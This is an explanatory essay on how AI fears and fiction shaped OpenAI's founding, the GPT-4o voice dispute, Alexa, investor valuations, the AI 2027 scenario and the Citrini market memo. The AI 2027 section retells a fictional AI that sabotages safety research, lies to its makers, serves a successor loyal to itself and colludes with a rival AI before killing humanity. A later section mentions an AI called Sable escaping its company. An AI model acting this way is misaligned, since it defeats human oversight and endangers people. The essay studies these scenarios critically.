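In February 2015 Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts*). Three months later he proposed to build it, which is consistent with that view if AI is coming anyway and a new developer would handle it more safely than whoever would otherwise build it first.

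Those two conditions aren't enough, because a new competitor can also make everyone hurry. Suppose Google working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a more careful OpenAI would have a 10% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. OpenAI's entry would then cut the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if competition adds eight percentage points to the risk from each of them, the total becomes 23%, which is higher than if Google had worked alone. These figures are invented, and nobody in 2015 knew the real ones. Anyone who founds a new laboratory is also likely to think it will be the careful one.

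Critics saw part of the problem within a week of the launch. Slate Star Codex objected that Altman and Musk kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. Someone whose name is redacted in the court filings sent the essay to Musk and warned that openness might increase the danger. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

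On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

Much less money arrived. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's count, Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work to reduce AI risks, granted it $30 million in 2017. A writer on Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI turned to business only after asking charities concerned about AI risk to pay for more computing power. If so, people who feared AI paid for part of its development and might have paid for more.

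When Musk left in 2018, his fear made him want to go faster. At the trial, OpenAI researcher Josh Achiam recalled the staff meeting. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes him as saying that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried that someone else" would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam called the plan unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. In Brockman's version, Musk said safety work had no purpose if the sheep cared about safety and the wolves did not. Both witnesses have large stakes in OpenAI, but their accounts fit Musk's emails from that winter, in which he warned of "certain failure relative to Google".

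OpenAI's leaders tried to use their Charter to give the company a way out of the race to AGI. The draft that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". The commitment depends on OpenAI judging a rival to be safe enough, and the founders had started the company because they didn't trust the leading rival. Seven former OpenAI leaders later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. By November 2024, The Verge Today (2024) described Altman and Musk as racing to own what both saw as the inevitable future of computing.

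In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also quotes the remark about OpenAI.

The part about DeepMind is true, since Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel. The part about OpenAI rests mainly on Altman's word. The legible founding emails don't mention Yudkowsky, though Bostrom's book draws on his ideas. Altman may also have exaggerated, because he was teasing a critic who considered his work a threat to everyone alive. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had said that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence came through Yudkowsky's writing and the people who read it.

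Yudkowsky has written on Twitter that nothing else Musk does could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. He thinks the people working on AI had begun to cooperate, and that Musk shifted the focus to who would get the technology.

Readers of the email archive disagree about how much OpenAI's launch mattered. One argues that it dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition. Another doubts that a friendlier talk with Page would have prevented the launch, because ambitious people tend to find reasons to start their own projects. Google and Facebook were already hiring AI researchers at very high salaries, so there would have been some kind of race anyway. But OpenAI, which might not have existed without the fears of 2015, forced its rivals to respond when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fiction's influence on these events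 was indirect. Vinge's stories helped to interest Yudkowsky in the singularity, he spent years turning that interest into arguments, and most of the people who built OpenAI encountered the ideas in that form.

### The voice in Her

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. It laughed, sang, changed its tone on request and stopped when someone interrupted it. Altman posted the single word "her" that day. Scarlett Johansson voices the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, and many listeners thought Sky, the voice in the demonstration, sounded like Johansson.

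A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she had declined. He contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead before he and Johansson had spoken. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice and hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky. Altman apologised for not communicating better but said that the voice was never intended to resemble Johansson's. He said it belonged to another actress, whom the company had cast before approaching Johansson.

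The available records support Altman on the timing. The Washington Post saw documents showing that OpenAI had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before Altman first approached Johansson, and the actress's agent said the company had never mentioned Johansson or the film. Sky had been available in ChatGPT since September 2023. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI hired an imitator because Johansson had refused. The records don't rule out that someone at OpenAI had the film in mind, since a company can look for a warm, slightly husky female voice without recording why.

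Altman clearly admired the film's design. In September 2023 he called its picture of how people would interact with AI "incredibly prophetic", and on the day of the demonstration he wrote that the new voice mode felt like AI from the movies. But in November 2023 he had also compared AI to a *Star Trek* computer, according to Fortune (2023), so he may only have been choosing comparisons that each audience would recognise.

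The shortcomings of OpenAI's earlier voice mode are enough to explain why the company built a faster one. The earlier version used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud, which took several seconds and lost the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o handled sound directly and replied in about a third of a second on average, close to the speed of human conversation. The film *Her* is a better explanation for the assistant's personality, because an assistant can be quick and accurate without giggling or flirting.

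OpenAI removed Sky and released the new voice mode to subscribers later that year with other voices. The product evidently didn't depend on sounding like Johansson, although nobody knows how many more people would have used it with a voice like hers. Altman's post was effective marketing because it led millions of people to listen for the resemblance, but it also gave Johansson's lawyers a reason to suspect imitation, which can be unlawful in California even when a company uses another performer.

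*Her* therefore certainly served as marketing. Altman probably also wanted talking to a computer to feel as it does in the film. There is no good evidence that the film determined what OpenAI's engineers built. It was also an odd choice for an advertisement, since the hero learns that his companion is in love with 641 other people and ends up heartbroken.

### Alexa and the Star Trek computer

Amazon has a stronger claim to have built a product from science fiction. Its executives have said for years that the ship's computer in *Star Trek* was their model for Alexa, the voice assistant in the Echo speaker. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, proposed the device in a January 2011 email that the journalist Brad Stone published in *Amazon Unbound*. He wanted a cheap machine with its "brains in the cloud" that people would control entirely by voice. The Echo went on sale in November 2014, and in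 2017 Amazon let owners call it "Computer", as the crew does on the *Enterprise*.

The computer on the *Enterprise* works as a specification because it has so little character. Crew members speak from anywhere in the room, without a screen or keyboard, and get a short answer. To copy that, Amazon's engineers had to make microphones that could pick out a voice across a noisy kitchen and software that listened for a wake word. The operating system in *Her* gives engineers far less to work from because it can do almost anything a brilliant person can do by telephone. In 2024, a company could mainly copy its manner.

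Even so, *Star Trek* can't fully explain why Amazon built Alexa when it did. The series was more than forty years old by then, and Google's head of search also used to name the show's computer as his goal. Speech recognition and cloud computing had recently become good enough for such a product, and Apple introduced its own assistant, Siri, in October 2011. The series probably influenced the form of the device more than the decision to make one. It also offered no business model, since nobody on the *Enterprise* pays to use the computer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

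### What investors were paying for by 2026

OpenAI's founders learned early that they couldn't raise enough money for computers from people drawn to its mission, such as readers of *Superintelligence*. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the company needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and then increase its spending exponentially every year. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

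Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that the company wanted insight into AI because Google's new chips and other advances were leaving Microsoft behind. He had seen a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that matched Microsoft's commercial interests at the time, according to KTVU. The investment was still speculative, but Scott described it as a response to a competitor he could observe.

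Later investors had much more evidence. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its latest monthly sales multiplied by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion the year before. The models were far more capable than anything Scott had seen, and customers could test them on their own work before paying. By the time of the trial, KTVU put the company's value at $852 billion.

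That is more than forty times the annualised revenue at the end of 2025, so the investors were mostly paying for what they expected to happen. Stories could still have influenced those expectations, and some of these investors may well imagine AGI with the help of films. But they could also have extrapolated from the sales figures without drawing on science fiction. If revenue tripled again, as it had just done, the price would be about fourteen times annual sales.

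## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, which extrapolates trends in AI and presents the result as a story. It opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. In the ending the authors considered more likely, AI has killed almost everyone by mid-2030. Because the story dates its events, readers can already check its first year and a half against what happened.

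### The authors and the plot

Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI. He left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His reputation as a forecaster came from a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the export limits came in 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted, and that the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

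Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the RAND Corporation, Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. They extrapolated trends in computing and test scores and wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the finished draft and started again. They also ran about 25 war games and got comments from more than a hundred people. Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, but did not decide what happened in them. Lifland says in Filan's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

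In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, Agent-2, which makes both countries more afraid of slowing down. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and puts 200,000 copies of it to work. By September, Agent-4 is making a year's progress on algorithms every week. It has also developed goals its makers didn't intend, and it sabotages the safety research that might expose it. The safety team becomes suspicious, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

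Readers then choose an ending. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and American officials come to depend on that successor. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two machines. In mid-2030 their joint replacement kills people with biological weapons because they occupy land it needs for factories.

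In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build models whose reasoning they can read. People survive and grow rich, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs.

### Forecast or fiction?

In an interview published as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the criticism that AI 2027 is just science fiction. He answered that most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He had noticed the difference at an earlier workshop on the future of AI, where some people wrote timelines with dates and others wrote about a day in the life of someone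 with an AI husband.

This distinction depends on what the authors intended, which readers can't check. It also fits one ending better than the other. The authors reached the race ending by asking at each stage what seemed most plausible. They plotted the slowdown ending the way novelists often plot books, starting from the outcome they wanted to depict, with humans still in control, and looking for the likeliest way to get there.

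*AI 2027* does, however, come with published reasoning and specific dates, such as March 2027 for the automation of coding. Readers can check its predictions against those dates, which they wouldn't do with a novel. It also lacks much of what makes novels absorbing. Most of its human characters are nameless figures such as "the President" and "the CEO", and the character with the most fully described motives is Agent-4.

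### What the authors learned from writing it

An analyst can write that an AI "might escape human control" without deciding who is in charge of it at the time, what its goals are or why nobody turns it off. Lifland told Filan that many people talk about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. Anyone who writes a plot has to answer these questions, and sometimes finds that the answers are inconsistent.

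Kokotajlo's favourite example came from a war game. A player suggested using very capable AIs to invent a lie detector that worked. Two presidents who distrusted each other could then sign a treaty, because each could have the other's cabinet questioned daily about cheating. The American president also tested his own staff for loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't thought about lie detectors before. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he had also realised that companies that fall behind in a race have a new reason to demand safety rules. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals demand such rules in July 2027, but by then it is too late.

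The authors also tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one with believable politics. Lifland considers this failure informative. It resembles Vinge's discovery that he couldn't extrapolate a plausible future past a certain point, and it has the same weakness as evidence, because events that five people can't imagine may still happen. The authors have since published a scenario with a much longer slowdown, though as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

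### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The main drawback of detail is that each added event makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a plot has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. Even if each of the ten steps is 90% likely, the whole plot has only about a 35% chance.

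Added detail tends to make a story feel more likely to readers, because each detail helps to explain the next. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

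Kokotajlo accepts the arithmetic and told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small". But the ending can still be likely if many other plots lead to it. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to the same disaster, each with a 2% chance, would give it a 40% chance. The number of routes to an AI disaster therefore matters more than the likelihood of this particular story, and a single story can't show how many there are.

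Removing every unlikely event would not make the story realistic either. Lifland gives the example of a world where something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include anything extraordinary, even though there is a 52% chance of at least one such event over two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events.

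The authors were also much less sure of some details than a reader would guess. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that Agent-4 develops. Many of them put the chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland's estimate is now lower, because keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. By the authors' estimates, AI could also take over without using the biological weapons, which are probably what most readers remember.

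A finished plot is also hard to change. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, the date he thought it was equally likely to come before or after, moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander says they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Few people who see the title will know this, or that the other authors expected it later still and Alexander advised readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

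### Vance and the other readers

Rodriguez and Cox write in a podcast introduction that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. It is unknown how many of them reached either ending. Lifland told Filan that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his own forecast. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, and the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Although the scenario was based on a year of research, Douthat still drew on *The Terminator* for one of his opening questions, asking when Skynet would be fully operational.

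Douthat interviewed Vance the following week. Vance said he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then be under the power of Chinese AI. He also said he hoped the Pope would offer leadership on AI.

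People who want tighter control of AI can quote Vance's worry, and people who want to race can quote his answer about China. Readers of *AI 2027* who fear AI will notice that the race kills everyone, while those who fear China will notice that Chinese spies steal the best model and that even the happier ending leaves America in charge of the world. Vance was already thinking about competition in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario may have made him more worried about losing control, but in his remarks he didn't identify any decision he made because of it.

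Kokotajlo had foreseen the second reading. He told Sun that AI companies might use the scenario to raise money, or cite China to justify cutting corners on safety, and that this kept him up at night a bit. He argues that companies would find another excuse without this one. He also compares the world to a bus heading for a cliff, and says it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate. This is persuasive if most of the people he reaches want AI development to stop, but less so for a reader who already thinks a rival's AI development is the main danger.

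The scenario was less successful at starting the debate its authors wanted. They offered prizes for alternative scenarios and received about fifteen entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought were poor. In one, a speech by the Pope led to world government. Lifland was disappointed that so few people built on the work, though he thinks people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer idea of the danger than other newcomers.

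### Is a scenario a disguised argument?

Some critics object to the form itself. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue, in Sun's summary, that *AI 2027* hides how much people can influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Ben Recht thinks forecasts in general mix evidence with advocacy because forecasters frame them to suit their own goals.

The authors reply that they wrote two endings partly to avoid looking too certain, and that they want other people to add more. In the story, a human vote decides between extinction and survival, so it is hard to argue that the story hides human influence. But Dai and Huang have a point about who gets to vote. About ten people in a room make the choice, while ordinary people protest and answer opinion polls, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments hold summits. Someone who read only *AI 2027* might reasonably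 conclude that there was nothing anyone else could do.

Recht's criticism fits the sequel better. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team recommending an international deal among all major powers. The sequel is openly advocacy, and Lifland had told Filan beforehand that it would be partly a prescription. Publishing the prediction and the recommendation a year apart makes it easier to judge them separately.

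Sun also asked whether the story could come true because AI systems would read it in their training data and imitate it. Kokotajlo answered that removing such stories would be sensible, but that a system whose loyalty depended on not having read them would be unsafe anyway. He compared it to a moon rocket found with raccoons living in its machinery, which would still be unsafe to board after the raccoons were removed.

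### The trouble with the model

AI 2027 backed up its story with a numerical model of when AI would automate coding. The model started from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems on tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. By METR's figures, the length of task that an AI can complete reliably, called its time horizon, had been doubling about every four months since 2024. AI 2027 also suggested that the doublings might get faster.

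That second assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this happens after 80 months. The percentage is very hard to measure, and this small change in it moves the date by more than three years.

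A critic who writes as titotal attacked the model in detail, and Sun summarises the complaint as a "dangerous illusion of certainty". Lifland says titotal made some good points and the team changed the model in response, as it did after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. But he thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work in general. By August 2026 the team had also conceded "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to fully automated coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

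AI 2027 also included a misleading graph alongside the story. Its curve was steeper than the central path the forecasters' model produced for a scenario of that speed, and they replaced it in December 2025. Time horizons in 2025 were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve, but only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the original.

These errors affected the plot less than one might expect. Lifland told Filan that the team forecast coding automation fairly late, and that the forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The 2027 date came earlier, from Kokotajlo's judgment that AI was already good at most things except long tasks. This is a problem because readers could easily have supposed that the date came from the charts.

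### How it compares with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the progress they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company in the story. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

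The authors graded their own predictions, but they don't seem to have been generous. They chose a harsher method than averaging the individual predictions, which would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. They were easier on the predictions without numbers, most of which they judged to be on pace. For example, they counted the prediction that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack as broadly correct, although they didn't think many people had used them that way.

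Their forecasts first moved later, then earlier again. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to about 2030. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the three expected. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters said that an AI better than any human at AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. In the story, it arrives in August 2027.

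The November change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the story. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI alone would be multiplying the pace by about 1.2, roughly as it was in the story in early 2026, when AI was making algorithms improve 50% faster and algorithms accounted for about half of all progress.

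Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but not the conclusions the forecasters drew from it. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. He also points out that the report is about AI speeding up AI research, and that reaching superintelligence from there may require data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. The forecasters are far from certain themselves, and put the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every intellectual task by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%.

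Politics has moved more slowly than the technology. In the story, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem in October 2027, after the leak. In the poll of June 2026, only 6% of voters listed it among their top two issues. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 did warn the public, but that warning was much less dramatic than the story's leaked memo about a model caught sabotaging its makers.

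*AI 2027* based its events for 2025 and 2026 on extending trend lines and warned that the rest was much less certain, so the record so far mostly tests its analysis. The parts that make it a story, such as the theft, the scheming model and the vote, all happen in 2027 or later. The forecast could be right about the first two years and still be wrong about all of those later events.

### A story with no dates to miss

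Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, used a story differently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Most of the book is argument, but the middle part tells how an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's route as only one possibility, but they claim to know how such a contest would end, much as someone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the champion's moves.

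This protects Yudkowsky and Soares from the arithmetic of the ten steps, because they aren't asking anyone to believe the steps. But it also means the story can't be evidence for their argument. If Sable's escape proves technically impossible, they can say that a smarter machine would find another way, and a reader who doubts the argument has no date by which to see who was right. *AI 2027* and the 2026 scenario *Europe 2031* both have a year in the title that critics can check them against. Lifland thinks the title *AI 2027* is one reason so many people argued about the year rather than anything else in the story.

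## The Citrini memo and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a memo called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on the newsletter site Substack. Like *AI 2027*, it described a scenario with specific dates, but it was about jobs and debts rather than a machine takeover. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell by more than 800 points. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

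Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic who had become the top finance writer on Substack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). His co-author, Alap Shah, is an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Shah had asked what would happen if the optimists were right about AI and this was bad for the economy.

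### From layoffs to mortgages

Citrini Research's memo, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as if on 30 June 2028, looking back on the crisis. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the memo's scenario, the trouble starts with software companies. A competent programmer with AI coding tools can copy the main functions of a commercial program in weeks, so customers demand discounts or build their own. Many software companies also charge per user, and a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI. Then AI assistants begin to shop for consumers. They compare prices on every order and choose the cheapest delivery app, which ruins DoorDash's business. They also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which hurts American Express.

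Workers who lose wages then spend less. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers make up half of American employment and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending (purchases people could do without). In one example, a product manager on $180,000 a year loses her job and then drives for Uber for $45,000. A 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more people.

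In most recessions companies cut investment when sales fall, which would slow the spread of AI. Citrini argues that companies will keep investing in AI because it replaces a larger cost, their staff. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Citrini therefore calls the process a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

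Debt turns the recession into a financial crisis. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks, have lent heavily to software firms, assuming that customers would keep renewing. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some of the losses fall on life insurers, and therefore on ordinary people's savings. Investors then start to doubt the $13 trillion of American home mortgages, because borrowers with excellent credit earn less than when they signed. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

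In the closing lines Citrini reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and says it is certain that some of this won't happen.

### Monday 23 February

Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports that the Dow fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. CNN, quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026), reported that shares of companies mentioned in the memo "tumbled", and that American Express had its worst day since April. But shares of some companies that Citrini never mentioned fell further.

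| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.13% | No | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| Datadog (software) | 11.28% | No | General fear of AI rivals |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 9.85% | No | General fear of AI rivals |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.89% | Yes | Trouble at Blue Owl |
| Capital One | 8.84% | Yes | |
| American Express | 7.20% | Yes | |
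| Ares (private equity) | 6.97% | No | Trouble at Blue Owl |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | |
| Blue Owl (private credit) | 3.35% | Yes | Limits on withdrawals from the previous week |

IBM's fall had its own obvious cause, Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still rely on and that runs largely on IBM's machines. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) attributes IBM's fall to the announcement and American Express's to the memo.

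IBM also made the Dow's loss that day look worse. The Dow gives more weight to companies with higher share prices, and a one-dollar change in any member's share price moved it by about six points. IBM's fall of almost $34 a share took roughly 200 points off the index. The S&P 500, a better guide to the whole market, had lost 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, describes investors that day selling shares in companies they thought AI would hurt.

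The trade news was also bad. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday. He announced a replacement tariff of 10% the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). On Monday the European Union paused approval of its trade deal with the United States. For some companies, it is unclear even whether the tariff changes helped or hurt. Analysts quoted in Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* expected Nike to benefit because its overall tariff bill would be lower than before the ruling, but its shares fell 3.55%.

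Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* at midday on Monday that the memo was "said to be" the immediate cause of the fall. He had never heard of Citrini and was relying on news articles about the memo. He also noticed that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen. The memo and the new tariff had both been public since the weekend, so neither easily explains why shares held steady at the opening and then dropped. Investors may have needed the morning to read a long memo, or they may have been reacting to press coverage of it or to Anthropic.

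Sosnick's note also contains some of the best evidence that the memo mattered. Over the previous two weeks, fear of AI had hit software companies, then insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and logistics firms. On Monday it reached card companies and banks, where Citrini had said the damage would spread. DoorDash's fall is also good evidence, because no Anthropic announcement explained it and the company doesn't depend much on imports. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* quotes the analyst Adam Crisafulli, who thought worry about AI was the main reason for the morning's losses. That worry could have come from the memo, Anthropic's announcement or both.

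### What an event study could show

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. Suppose American Express has an α of zero and usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. When the market fell 1.0%, its expected return was −1.2%. Its actual return was −7.2%, so its abnormal return was −6.0%. The calculation removes the effect of the market's fall but can't show which news caused the rest.

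No published study seems to isolate the memo's effect. The closest is *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), which tests for the effect of Anthropic's COBOL announcement and doesn't discuss the memo in its analysis. Gong compared the returns of 31 companies with a benchmark of seven software and technology firms. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that sell or maintain old computer systems, including IBM, did 6.4% worse than the benchmark on average, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies did 2.6% worse.

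Leaving out the 23rd shrinks the first figure to 0.9% and turns the second into a small gain, so nearly all the damage happened on the one day when the memo, the tariffs and the COBOL news were all affecting prices. Gong had also reasoned that banks might gain from cheaper modernisation. Their losses suggest that something besides the COBOL news hurt them, plausibly Citrini's warning about lenders and card companies. Gong's benchmark also includes ServiceNow, one of the first companies hurt in the memo's scenario. If the memo pushed the benchmark down, subtracting the benchmark hides part of the memo's effect.

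The same problem arises with any news that affects the whole economy, which is why EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events* treats such events separately from company news. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the standard method is especially misleading in volatile periods and when an event's timing is related to market conditions. Both conditions apply to the Citrini memo, which went viral during a run of AI sell-offs.

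A better study would pair the companies Citrini named with close rivals it left out, matched for their exposure to AI, tariffs and private credit, and would choose the pairs before looking at prices. It would then track prices minute by minute to see whether the named companies fell as the memo spread or when the news about IBM came out. It would also check how often similar gaps between the paired companies appear on ordinary days. The three private-capital firms in the table allow only a crude version of this comparison. Citrini named KKR and Blue Owl but not Ares. KKR fell further than Ares, but Blue Owl fell much less.

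### Would lost wages sink the economy?

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It mocks the idea that a Substack post could foresee the destruction of jobs when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. Unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable.

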